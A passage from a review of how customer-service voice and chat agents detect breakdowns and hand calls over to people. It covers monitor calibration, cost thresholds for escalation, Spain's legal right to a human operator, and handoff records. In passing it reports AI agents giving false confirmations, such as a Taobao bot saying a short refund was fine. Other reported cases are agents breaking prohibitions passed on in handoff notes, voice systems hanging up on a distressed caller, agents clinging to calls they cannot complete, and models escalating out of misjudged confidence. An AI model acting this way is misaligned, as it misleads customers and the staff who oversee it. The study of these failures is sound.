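Good calibration on a test set doesn't guarantee good calibration on live calls. The monitor was trained on chats in which most replies counted as breakdowns, so its scores are likely to be too high for calls in which hardly any do. A company can check this by having somebody listen to a few hundred turns that scored around 0.8 in an ordinary week and count how many were breakdowns.

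#### What "escalate" means there

Ghassel and colleagues propose a system that handles suspected breakdowns without bringing in a human operator. Llama 3.3 70B drafts a reply, and a monitor checks it before it reaches the user. If the monitor flags the draft with enough confidence, a larger model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, writes a new one. The monitor checks the new reply too, and the process can repeat up to a set number of times. The researchers tested how well the monitor detects breakdowns, but not how often a rewritten reply avoids one.

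They estimate that this would cost 54% less than using the largest model for everything. The estimate is for a chat of 15 turns in which the monitor passes on 10% of the replies:

| Who writes the replies | Cost per chat |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, every time | 4.6 cents |
| The 70B model, with the monitor and 405B for 10% of replies | 2.1 cents |
| The 70B model alone | 1.4 cents |

The system is therefore 54% cheaper than the largest model but 54% more expensive than the 70B model without a monitor. A company that already uses a medium-sized model would pay more and should ask what it gets in return. The calculation leaves out the cost of drafts that the 70B model writes and the monitor rejects. Including it lowers the saving over the largest model to about 51%.

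### Monitors that listen, in 2026

Newer language models can process audio directly, so a company can give one a recording and ask about it in plain words. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested this at Salesforce in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people rated 209 recordings of customer-support calls from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clarity and the handling of interruptions. The model scored finished recordings, but the results also matter for live monitoring.

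The model's score for handling accents came within one point of the human raters' average in 92% of the recordings. However, the raters' scores averaged 4.88, so a program that always answered 5 would have come that close in at least 88% of recordings. On most qualities, the raters hardly agreed about which calls were better, so there was little for the model to match.

The researchers deliberately distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound. Human raters lowered their clarity scores for all eight, but the model lowered its clarity score for none. The model did mark down four of them for unnatural speech, which the raters did not. An audio monitor may therefore react to a bad line but report the wrong problem, and an alert based on the clarity score alone would have missed all eight recordings.

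When the researchers replaced the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model ranked the calls about as well as the old one but gave markedly lower scores on several qualities. A company that sends an alert whenever a score falls below 3 would get many more alerts after such a switch, even if its calls hadn't changed.

Michael and colleagues found a similar problem with frustrated patients. The two older Gemini models did somewhat better with sound than with the transcript, but they are due for retirement, and their successor does worse with sound. Two small open models also did worse with sound, at least when the researchers told them to attend to the voice.

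The researchers also trained their own classifiers on 30 of Ufonia's calls. The best one scored 71.6% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of frustrated turns caught and the share of calm turns passed. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.2% from sound, and a classifier given only the number of words the patient had said scored 57.3%. But the trained classifiers failed on the short answers that matter most. One caught 15 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in the six calls the researchers labelled most thoroughly, but none of the 18 in the other 24 calls. The two groups of calls differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Because an overall score can be good despite such a gap, Michael and colleagues argue that developers must also show that a classifier catches short frustrated turns in the calls it will monitor.

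Requests to repeat or clarify something are a narrower target than a caller's mood and may be easier to detect. *Mm, Wat?* (2025) combines words with the rhythm and melody of speech to recognise such requests between people in Dutch conversations about a task. A caller who says "what?" after the agent's question is directly signalling a breakdown.

*Local or Escalate?* (2026) predicts wrong answers without a separate monitor. The researchers trained a small classifier on the internal numbers that a speech model produces before it answers a question. If the classifier's score for a likely wrong answer passes a threshold, the question goes to a stronger model, again not to a person. A filter excludes turns that don't ask for information, such as "okay" or "stop". The classifier adds little computation because the speech model already produces the numbers, and it leaves that model unchanged.

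The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of practice questions would go to the stronger model, and then kept it fixed. When the mix of questions changes, so does the share that passes the threshold. The share of calls that alert a supervisor would likewise change if an insurer changed its phone menu or a bank's callers suddenly started asking about a data leak. A company should keep a labelled set of its own calls, most of them ordinary, and rerun the detector on them whenever it changes the agent or the detector. It should add recent calls regularly, because old calls don't reflect later changes in callers' behavior.

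## Deciding when a human must take over

A breakdown detector estimates how likely a call is to go wrong. To decide whether to transfer the call to a person, a company also has to know what that person's time costs and what a failed call costs. But some calls need a person however well the automated agent is doing, for example because the caller has asked for one. A company can make these cases fixed triggers for a transfer and use the estimate only for the rest.

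### Triggers that hold whatever the score

A caller who asks for a person should get one, even if the automated agent has a 97% chance of booking her appointment. In Spain, Law 10/2025 on customer service (BOE, 2025) forbids companies to serve customers only through answering machines or similar systems. A customer who phones with a question or complaint has a legal right to a person whenever she asks for one during the call. If that person doesn't satisfy her, she can ask for a supervisor, who must speak to her during the same call or, if nobody is free within three minutes, may call back the same working day. The company may not hang up on her because the wait is long.

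Companies must meet 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes on average, counted from the request. Because the wording combines a percentage with an average, the safer reading is the stricter one, that at least 95% of requests must reach a person within three minutes. The wait includes any time the automated agent spends asking a caller to repeat a misheard "operator" or trying to talk her out of the request. The burden of proof lies with the company. Outside finance, it must also measure its service regularly and hire an accredited auditor to confirm that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. Its log therefore needs to record when each caller asked for a person and when one answered.

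The law covers suppliers of basic services such as energy, water, post and passenger transport, as well as other firms that sell to consumers and exceed a size limit, such as 250 employees. It has been in force since 28 December 2025, according to CAEB's *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026), a circular from a Balearic employers' confederation. Companies have twelve months to adapt, and Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a summary for businesses, gives 28 December 2026 as the deadline.

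Banks and insurers in Spain follow the rules for their own sector first. The same law amended those rules, which now guarantee a human operator and forbid purely automatic phone service but don't specify a maximum wait in minutes. A lawyer would have to determine whether the three-minute limit applies to them. The right to a human operator also doesn't extend to everyone who talks to a voice agent. For example, an insurance employee who answers a call from Infinitus's agent is not a customer, so a law like this wouldn't help her.

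In the United States, a similar proposal, U.S. Congress' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), would require a business that uses AI on customer calls to say so at the start and, if the customer asks, to transfer them immediately to a person located in the country. Where possible, customers could ask by saying a word such as "agent". The bill covers calls that a business places as well as those it receives. It is not law, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, still showed it in committee in June 2026. Other federal or state rules may already apply to a call, so a company has to check those separately.

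Even a fixed trigger depends on software that can make mistakes. A system that listens for the word "agent" will react to "the agent who sold me the policy", and a speech recogniser can miss the word on a bad line. Asking callers whether they would like to speak to a person guards against mistaken transfers, and a phone key that always leads to a person works even when the recogniser misses the word.

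Vulnerable callers are harder to recognise, because many don't say they need help. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers who report a suspicious payment and sends each case to the fraud, scams or disputes team. A separate program, also built on a language model, checks whether the customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability. If so, it guides the customer to another channel, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

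In tests, this program had a precision and recall above 90% in all the main situations that called for a handoff. At a recall of just over 90%, almost one in ten customers who need a person would still be left with the automated agent. The tests also used a prepared set of trigger phrases, and people in distress may express themselves quite differently, especially on the phone.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on a score for the caller's emotional state. The bank's experts and GPT-4.1 answered yes-or-no questions about the agent's conversations. They agreed at least 79% of the time on whether the agent had kept to the rules and got its facts right, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, where coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. It is safer to base the trigger for a handover on what the caller says, for instance that she has just lost her husband or doesn't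 understand what the bank is asking. Spain's rules on access to customer service likewise require a company to presume that a customer is vulnerable if she says so. Callers who are at least 65 or have a disability also get priority on the phone.

Emergencies need the same treatment, but faster. If someone rings her gas supplier about a bill and mentions a smell of gas, she needs the emergency line, however likely the agent is to answer her billing question. A company can't leave this to the voice agent's judgement. When Bartelds and colleagues had four commercial voice systems play an emergency dispatcher, all four hung up on a person in tears.

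Another fixed trigger is doubt about an irreversible action. Before the agent reveals account details or sends money, the records must show that the right person has asked for it and that the procedure allows it. If one more question to the caller doesn't settle the doubt, the agent should stop and bring in a person. The procedure may also reserve some steps for staff, as the invented bank's does for disputed payments. In that case, transferring the call is part of the procedure and doesn't count as a breakdown.

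### A threshold from two costs

For the remaining calls, a company can calculate when a takeover is worthwhile. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for software that has made a prediction and must either act on it or pass the decision to a person. The error cost is the loss from acting on a wrong prediction, and the labour cost is the expense of the person's time. Acting on a correct prediction incurs no loss.

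Applied to a call, with p as the chance that the agent will succeed, the comparison is as follows:

expected cost of leaving the call with the agent = (1 − p) × error cost

cost of a takeover = labour cost

A takeover is cheaper when the labour cost is below (1 − p) × error cost, which rearranges to

p < 1 − labour cost / error cost

Suppose a takeover takes six minutes of a trainer's time and a failed call takes sixty, because somebody has to ring the insurer again. The trainer should then take over when the call's chance of succeeding without help falls below 1 − 6/60, or 90%.

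| Chance that the agent succeeds | Expected cost of leaving the call | Cost of a takeover | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.8 | 6 | Leave it |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| 80% | 12 | 6 | Take over |
| 50% | 30 | 6 | Take over |

Given these times, a trainer should join a call even if it will probably go well. If each call has an 85% chance of success, she would be unnecessary in 17 calls out of 20, but her twenty visits would take 120 minutes and prevent three failures that would take 180. By the same reasoning, a flag is worth answering if the chance that it is right exceeds 6/60, or 10%. If one in ten live calls broke down, about 16% of MultConDB's flags would be right, so answering them would save time. If only one in fifty did, about 4% would be right, and answering them would take more time than it saved.

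The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a failure cost 12 minutes, the threshold would fall to 50%, and if it cost 600, it would rise to 99%. Irreversible actions need a fixed trigger because their thresholds would be even higher. If an error cost 6,000 minutes, the software would have to distinguish a 99.8% chance of success from a 99.95% chance. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand calls, a company would need to check about 3,000 calls and find no failures. Few companies will have done that for each kind of action, and some harms, such as revealing a debt to a stranger, can't be measured in minutes.

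The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows as the estimate drifts from the truth in either direction. Suppose the software is meant to call a trainer when the agent's chances fall below 90%, but always overstates them by ten percentage points. It will then call a trainer only when the true chance falls below 80%. A call with a true chance of 82% stays with the agent at an expected cost of 10.8 minutes, although a takeover would have cost 6. Software that understates the chances by five points sends a trainer to a call with a true chance of 93%, where leaving the agent alone would have had an expected cost of only 4.2 minutes.

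### What language models do when they choose for themselves

Many voice agents have no separate detector, and the language model itself decides when to pass the call on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make such decisions. The tasks were predictions, not calls:

- whether a hotel guest would cancel;
- whether a lender would approve a loan;
- whether readers would find a comment toxic;
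- which of two films a viewer would prefer.

The model received the case and a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that 91% of applicants with a similar credit score got their loan. It made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

The researchers varied the stated accuracy and fitted a line to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases. A model with a high threshold is cautious and hands over even when it is quite likely to be right.

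| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half of its cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

For the last two models, the fitted line never falls to one half, so they would escalate most cases even if the hint promised perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the test did not specify what is lost by escalating or by failing. But a company that loses 6 minutes on each escalation and 60 on each failed call needs a threshold of 90%, and an agent that behaved like GPT-5-mini would keep calls it had only a 55% chance of completing. The company would lose an average of 27 minutes on each of those calls, instead of 6 by escalating. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. The larger Qwen model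 was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

The models were also poor judges of their own accuracy. To measure this, the researchers left out the hint, noted how often each model escalated, and looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same rate. On average, the models were right 75% to 80% of the time but escalated as if they expected to be right 76% to 97% of the time. GPT-5-mini's averages were close, at 80% expected and 78% achieved, because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some toxic comments. Because an average can hide such errors, a company should compare the agent's confidence with its results separately for each kind of call.

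Telling a model about the costs helped only some of the time. The researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%, and counted how often the models made the cheaper choice:

| What the model got | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hint | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
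| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training helped much more. The worked answers used to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. After fine-tuning, the model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not part of its training.

Without the hint, the share of right choices dropped to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chance of success. During a phone call nobody tells the agent that chance, so the number has to come from a detector whose scores the company has checked against real calls. Ordinary code can then apply the threshold, so the language model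 doesn't need to.

All eight models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The thresholds varied so much within a single model family that a company should measure them again whenever it changes the model.

### When few supervisors are free

The cost of six minutes is right only if the trainer would otherwise be idle. If several calls need her, joining one means leaving the others, and the loss on those is part of the price. Suppose that four calls raise a flag at the same moment:

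| Call | Chance that the agent succeeds | Cost of a failure | Expected saving from a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 60 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| B | 60% | 60 | 24 − 6 = 18 |
| C | 30% | 60 | 42 − 6 = 36 |
| D | 90% | 600 | 60 − 6 = 54 |

Four trainers can cover every call, but if there are only two, they should join calls D and C. D comes first because a failure there would be so serious, even though its agent is the most likely to succeed. A system that ranked calls only by the chance of failure would put D last.

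The shortage also lowers the threshold. Any trainer who joined another call would give up at least the 18 minutes she could save on B, so a takeover counts as 6 + 18 = 24 minutes. The threshold drops from 90% to 1 − 24/60, or 60%, for ordinary calls and from 99% to 96% for calls like D. A company can set its software to lower the threshold as the queue grows and raise it again when trainers are free.

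A company can't relax the fixed triggers when its staff are busy. Spanish law, for example, requires an energy supplier to connect callers to a person within three minutes, even on a busy Monday, and to employ enough people to do so. Managers should therefore work out how many staff the fixed triggers need at the busiest hour, and use the score only to assign the remaining staff. If those staff often have to ignore calls that score below the normal threshold, managers can use the savings lost on those calls to estimate the value of hiring another person.

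### Earlier research on handing over chats

The cost rule doesn't settle when in a conversation a person should take over. Early research on this question used typed customer service chats and models that are tiny by today's standards. In *Time to Transfer* (2020), Liu, Gao and colleagues collected 7,500 Chinese chats about clothing and make-up from Taobao, an online marketplace. Experts marked every message at which the chatbot should hand over to a person, which was when the customer asked for one, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative feelings, and sometimes when either side repeated itself. They marked about 19% of the messages, and more than nine in ten chats contained at least one marked message.

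The researchers' detector reached an F1 of 67 on the clothing chats and 69 on the make-up chats, compared with 62 for the best earlier method on each. It compared each message with the previous ones to catch repetition, and also used the text's difficulty and an emotion score. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered F1 by 3.5 to 5.5 points, more than removing the emotion score did. Telepathy Labs later similarly found that the course of a phone call revealed frustration better than the emotional tone of the words.

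Because F1 ignores near misses, Liu and colleagues also proposed a measure that gives partial credit, which shrinks with distance:

credit = exp(−d² / 2T²)

In this formula, d is the number of messages between the detector's handoff and the nearest one the experts marked, and T is the tolerance. A handoff one message away earns a credit of 0.61 when T = 1 and 0.95 when T = 3. Another setting, λ, makes the credit depend on whether the handoff is early or late. With λ = 0.5 and T = 1, a handoff one message early earns 0.72 and one a message late earns 0.37, which suits a company that cares more about its customers' patience than its staff's time. A negative λ favors late handoffs instead. If a chat needed no handoff, the detector earns full credit for not triggering one.

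However, the measure averages over the handoffs that the detector proposes and ignores the ones it misses. In one of the printed chats, the experts marked the seventh message, where the chatbot sent a long text about promotions, the ninth, where the customer didn't understand how to order, and the twelfth, where she asked whether any human was there. A detector that reacted only to the twelfth would get full credit. For live calls, it would be better to measure the distance from the first point where a person was needed.

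A year later, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network*, trained one model to predict both the handoff and the customer's rating. Chats tended to have lower ratings when the need for a handoff came later. This doesn't prove that an earlier takeover would have pleased the customers, because annotators marked where they thought a person was needed, not where one joined. A customer who still has a problem at the end will probably give a poor rating anyway.

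In *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022) took the cost of labour into account by training the 2020 detector to avoid needless transfers as well as to find the right ones. Its F1 stayed about the same, but its timing score was slightly lower on the clothing chats. They measured waste as the share of a detector's errors that were needless transfers, and this share fell. The measure can mislead because it also falls when a detector misses more of the transfers it should make. A detector with 40 needless transfers and 60 missed ones scores 40%. If it misses 100 instead, it scores 29%, although it wastes just as much of the staff's time and leaves more customers stuck. Counting both kinds of error and multiplying each by its cost to the company would be a better measure.

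### How late the evidence comes

In a live call, the decision comes up again after every turn, so a trainer can wait and see. The cost threshold leaves out this option because it compares taking over now only with never taking over.

Suppose that the agent has an 85% chance of success. With costs of 6 and 60, the threshold says that she should join, at a cost of 6. If she waits instead, in 85 calls out of 100 nothing happens and she has spent nothing. In the other 15 the trouble becomes visible, she joins then, and she saves the call with some probability h:

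expected cost of waiting = 0.15 × (6 + (1 − h) × 60)

| Chance of saving the call once the trouble is visible | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of joining now |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4 | 6 |
| 70% | 3.6 | 6 |
| 43% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 6 |

Waiting does much less harm if the trouble shows while the trainer can still repair it. If she could save fewer than about 43% of the calls by the time it shows, she should join without waiting for signs of trouble. These chances are invented, and the calculation assumes that a trainer who joins early always succeeds. But it shows that a company needs to know how late the signs of trouble appear as well as how likely the trouble is.

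The language models that rated the failed BETOLD calls for Baidya and colleagues also rated a private set of failed customer-support conversations, turn by turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. These had failed mostly because nobody solved the problem, for example because the troubleshooting was incomplete, a promised follow-up never came or the customer gave up. In both sets, few turns had an average rating of 4 or more, and the first of them came late:

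| Failed conversations | Turns rated 4 or more | Position of the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Booking calls (BETOLD) | 5.4% | 84% of the way through |

Human annotators who rated 50 conversations and agent runs found the same pattern, though their individual ratings agreed only moderately to strongly with the models'. In a typical ten-turn BETOLD call, the 84% point leaves one or two turns for a rescue. If a 105-turn call to an insurer followed the customer-support pattern, a trainer would have about 28 turns, which may be plenty if only one question is missing.

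Some of this lateness may come from BETOLD's rule, which counts late hang-ups and requests for an operator, so the most telling turn will often be one of the last. The models also made their ratings in hindsight. A turn that looks decisive once the ending is known may have looked harmless at the time, and several small signs may have been visible before it. Baidya and colleagues treat the ratings as a description, not as proof of what caused the failures.

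In their detector, a number called α sets the balance between accuracy and speed. The part that decides whether to raise an alert learned to maximise

α × reward for a correct verdict − (1 − α) × cost of delay

Suppose an alert 30% of the way through a call would be right 65% of the time, and one at 80% would be right 80% of the time. An alert's score is α times its accuracy minus (1 − α) times the share of the call that has passed. With α at 0.8, the early alert scores 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46 and the late one 0.48, so waiting is better. With α at 0.5, the early alert scores 0.175 and the late one 0.

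In the tests, a higher α reliably led to later alerts on both kinds of conversation. The researchers compared the results with those of a plain cutoff, which raises an alert as soon as the estimated chance of failure passes a fixed level. They scored each method on how good a range of combinations of accuracy and speed it offered, where higher is better:

| Method | Customer support | Booking calls |
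|---|---|---|
| Trigger with adjustable α | 0.734 | 0.584 |
| Plain cutoff on the same estimate | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Best prompted large model | 0.710 | 0.505 |

The trigger and the plain cutoff use the same estimate of failure, so the difference comes from how they decide when to alert. The trigger also depends on how far the conversation has progressed and what has happened in it. A single threshold for the whole call is therefore a reasonable start, but a company with enough recorded calls can do better by varying it.

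However, α can't replace the two costs, because the training treats a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad. With costs of 6 and 60, a false alarm wastes 6 minutes, while a miss costs 54 minutes more than a successful takeover would have. A company with these costs would have to change the reward and retrain the trigger. The study also didn't test what happens after an alert, so a better score doesn't yet mean that more calls succeed.

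No setting of α helps with trouble that never becomes visible in the conversation. The invented bank customer who wasn't told about her recent payments thanked the agent and hung up, and the error wouldn't have come to light until she read her statement. The last good moment to catch such an error is just before the agent says goodbye. Software can then compare the log with the required steps, and if one is missing, the agent can still carry it out or ask the caller to hold for a person.

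## Carrying out the takeover and what it can still repair

People often repair misunderstandings without outside help. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which speakers began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. At that rate, an hour-long call to an insurer would contain more than 40 repairs, too many for any company to bring in a person each time. The agent has to make ordinary repairs itself and bring in a person while the call can still be saved.

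### Repairs the agent can make

The simplest repair is to ask again, but the right question depends on why the agent missed the words. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, separate two causes. If noise or lost audio hid a word, the agent should ask the caller to repeat it or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the speech recogniser fails on an unfamiliar word, such as a rare surname, repeating it will probably produce the same error, so the agent should ask the caller to spell it. Their software uses the recogniser's internal calculations to guess the cause and to find places where the recogniser left words out. A language model then phrases the question.

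The researchers tested up to three rounds of questions with simulated callers. The table gives the word error rate after each round:

| Recordings | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Indian accents | 6.1% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Financial conference calls with added noise | 17.6% | 15.2% | 13.9% | 12.1% |

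With Indian accents, the first question brought 86% of the improvement. In the noisy recordings, later questions kept helping, but the simulated callers answered in a clean synthetic voice. On a real bad line, the caller's second attempt may be as hard to hear as the first. When the researchers gave the replies the original speakers' accents, the improvement on the Indian-accent recordings shrank by about a third.

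An agent can also ask the caller to repeat less. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, have it quote the words on either side of a doubtful stretch and ask what came in between. For each word, their software estimates how many errors a repetition would correct:

expected errors = e × [(1 − d) + d × l]

Here e is the chance of an error that a repetition would fix, d is the chance that such an error consists of missing words, and l is the number of words missing. If e is 0.6, d is 0.5 and l is 3, the expected number of errors is 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.2. The software asks for a repetition when the expected number of errors in a stretch of speech exceeds a fixed penalty for interrupting plus a penalty for each repeated word. For example, if interrupting counts as one error and each repeated word as a tenth of an error, the penalty for asking for three words is 1.3, so the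 software would ask if the expected number of errors in them were 1.7.

This method reduced word errors by up to 24% in recordings of meetings and dinner parties, which are quite unlike phone calls. The formula also weights all words equally, but a company should give a digit in a member number far more weight than a word in a greeting.

Correcting the transcript is not enough if the agent has already acted on the wrong words. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent may stop talking when the caller interrupts but still carry out the old request. In an example from *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025), a user asks to transfer 50 euros to Robert and then says "No 40". The assistant must change the first transfer rather than make a second one, so each tool call needs a field that distinguishes a correction from a new request.

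Retrying a failed step needs similar care. If a booking request times out, the booking may still have gone through, so the agent should look it up before sending the request again. Otherwise, the caller may end up with two appointments.

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated written complaints based on real ones. The models often offered compensation before establishing what was wrong, and they did much better when they had all the customer's information from the start. Giving GPT-5 a procedure to follow raised its average complaint-handling score from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5.

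### When another attempt does more harm than good

Some agents respond to every breakdown the same way. Ohashi, Agatsuma and colleagues (2023), in *Team Irisapu Project Description for DRC2023*, built a robot travel agent that checked for a breakdown at every turn. When it found one, it apologised, said it might have misheard, and asked the customer to say it again. A bug made the robot take more than a minute to answer, so its poor ratings are weak evidence about the approach. But a fixed phrase like this doesn't tell the customer which words to repeat, and using it a second time is unlikely to work any better.

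Each failed attempt also gives the caller another reason to hang up. Take the invented costs from the previous section, 6 minutes for a takeover and 60 for a failed call. Suppose that one caller in ten hangs up when another attempt fails, and that a person then takes over the other nine calls successfully. If s is the chance that the attempt works, its expected cost is

(1 − s) × (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 6) = (1 − s) × 11.4

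An attempt with a 70% chance of working takes 3.4 minutes on average, less than the 6 minutes for an immediate takeover. With a 30% chance, it takes 8.0 minutes, so the agent should pass the call on. The two options take the same time when the chance is about 47%.

A reasonable starting rule is to allow one repetition and then one attempt by another method, such as spelling, the phone's keypad or a different identifying detail, before a person takes over. A company can adjust the rule by counting how often second and third attempts succeed in its calls and how often callers hang up after them. The agent should stop sooner if it replaces one wrong value with another, as agents sometimes did when Ray and Barres had them collect names and numbers.

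McKinsey's *When AI voice agents struggle* warns that if a company's target is to keep calls away from staff, its agent will go on trying to resolve calls that it should transfer. It gives no figures, but simulated calls suggest that agents do keep many calls they can't complete. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the best of four agents completed 44.7% of its calls, yet the agents transferred only 4.1% of calm callers and 7.6% of angry ones. The tasks didn't require a transfer and the angry callers hadn't asked for one, so the extra transfers were probably a reaction to their tone.

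### What the person needs to see

When a person takes over, the software first has to stop the automated agent's speech and deal with any tool call still in progress. Otherwise, a bank's agent could order a replacement card while an employee is ordering one too.

The person taking over needs to know what has happened in the call so far. *Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover* (Yamashita and Higashinaka, 2022) describes 60 conversations in which two human operators repeatedly replaced each other. For consultations and sales, the researchers found it useful to record information as label-value pairs, such as "delivery date: Friday". To record the conversation itself, they recommend keeping each question with its answer.

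For the invented bank customer who doesn't recognise a payment, such a record could look like this:

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Reason for the transfer | Caller doesn't recognise a payment of £84 and wants a person |
| Identity | Confirmed with date of birth and postcode |
| Done, according to the bank's system | Card blocked |
| Promised but not done | New card |
| Still to do | Open a dispute, confirm the address, order the card |
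| Uncertain | Caller last used the card on the 5th or the 15th |
| Not allowed | A refund before the disputes team has opened a case |

The entries under "done" should come from the log, so that the employee doesn't rely on a false confirmation from the agent. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the record of an agent's steps and tool calls.

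The last row matters because prohibitions can lose their force in a handover. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested notes that one AI agent passes to another. When the notes stated a prohibition directly, the receiving agent obeyed it in all 120 runs. When a deadline came before the prohibition, the prohibition lost its force in 34% of runs, and the agent did what was forbidden in 28%. People may read such notes more carefully, but someone with a caller waiting reads quickly. The software should therefore copy prohibitions word for word into a separate field.

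*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), which also concerns AI receivers, compares several kinds of handoff record, including the end of the transcript, a structured list of facts and remaining work, a prose summary, and the whole history. A person taking over a call could use more than one. The structured list is quick to read, and the last few turns show what the caller has just said. The whole transcript should be available for checking, but nobody can read 105 turns while an insurance employee waits. A recording of the last few seconds would help when the transcript may be wrong.

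According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), when a human takes over, Microsoft's Copilot Studio gives the employee the conversation history and the values the agent has collected, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. Neither company's documentation describes a test of whether the employee understood what they received. A simple test is to have trainers read the record and then ask them what the caller wants and what remains to be done.

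### Telling the caller and handing back control

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) recommends that the system start the transfer itself, tell the person on the other end that it is happening and why, and pass on enough information that nobody has to repeat anything. These are design principles the paper collects, not experimental results, but they take little effort to follow. The bank's agent could say, "I can't open a dispute myself, so I'm connecting you to a colleague. I've told them about the £84 payment."

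The employee can avoid repeating questions by confirming what the record contains. Asking "You don't recognise the payment of £84, is that right?" takes a few seconds and lets the caller correct a misheard amount. If the bank requires a second identity check, the employee should explain why.

The human operator may be slow to step in. Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, studied spoken conversations in which an animated character listened to a user talk about a topic such as a holiday, and a remote operator could speak through the character. In pilot sessions, operators decided for themselves when to take over, and nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers suspected that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, unwilling to interrupt or unable to judge the moment. They then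 added prompts to take over that gave a reason, such as four seconds of silence or two very short answers in a row.

In the main experiment, 20 students talked to the automatic system for eight minutes each, 20 to the system with prompted takeovers, and 20 to a human operator throughout. In the second group, the operator typically stepped in four or five times, spoke for about three seconds each time and handed control back. These students rated the character's empathy and interest higher than the automatic group did. The differences between these two groups in naturalness, satisfaction and timing were small enough to be due to chance. Students who talked to the human operator throughout gave the highest ratings on every measure.

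Of the 16 students who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that it had improved the conversation, even though the operator's voice differed noticeably from the character's. But that group had only one operator, who knew the purpose of the study, and the conversations had no task that could fail.

When a call has a task to complete, control can return to the agent if the person who took over has removed the obstacle and the agent can complete the remaining steps. The agent also needs a record of what the person said and did, or it may repeat a question or undo a correction. If the caller asked for a person, that person should stay until the end of the call. If the agent missed a single question, such as whether there is an active prior authorisation, a trainer may only need to privately instruct it to ask.

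### The Alibaba experiment

The largest body of evidence on whether such rescues work comes from text chats. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them, chosen at random, supervised an AI system that handled certain routine chats, while handling all their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the system. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial, and about 6% were of the routine kind.

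In one chat the researchers reproduce, a customer who had paid 653 was refunded only 598. The AI system replied that the refund had gone through and that nothing was wrong. A worker took over, checked that she had the right order number, found that the customer hadn't claimed a service fee, and refunded the difference. The customer thanked her.

With AI in use, routine chats became about 17% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again about the same problem within seven days. Ratings of the chats that workers handled themselves rose by 0.09 points, perhaps because workers switched away from those chats less often. The change in ratings across all chats could be due to chance.

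To find out when human intervention helped, the researchers studied 11,069 routine chats that the AI system had handled under supervision. They matched each one with a similar chat that a worker without the system had handled alone. The changes in this table are relative to the matched chats:

| How the AI chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond the AI's abilities, and a worker took over | 4,879 | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
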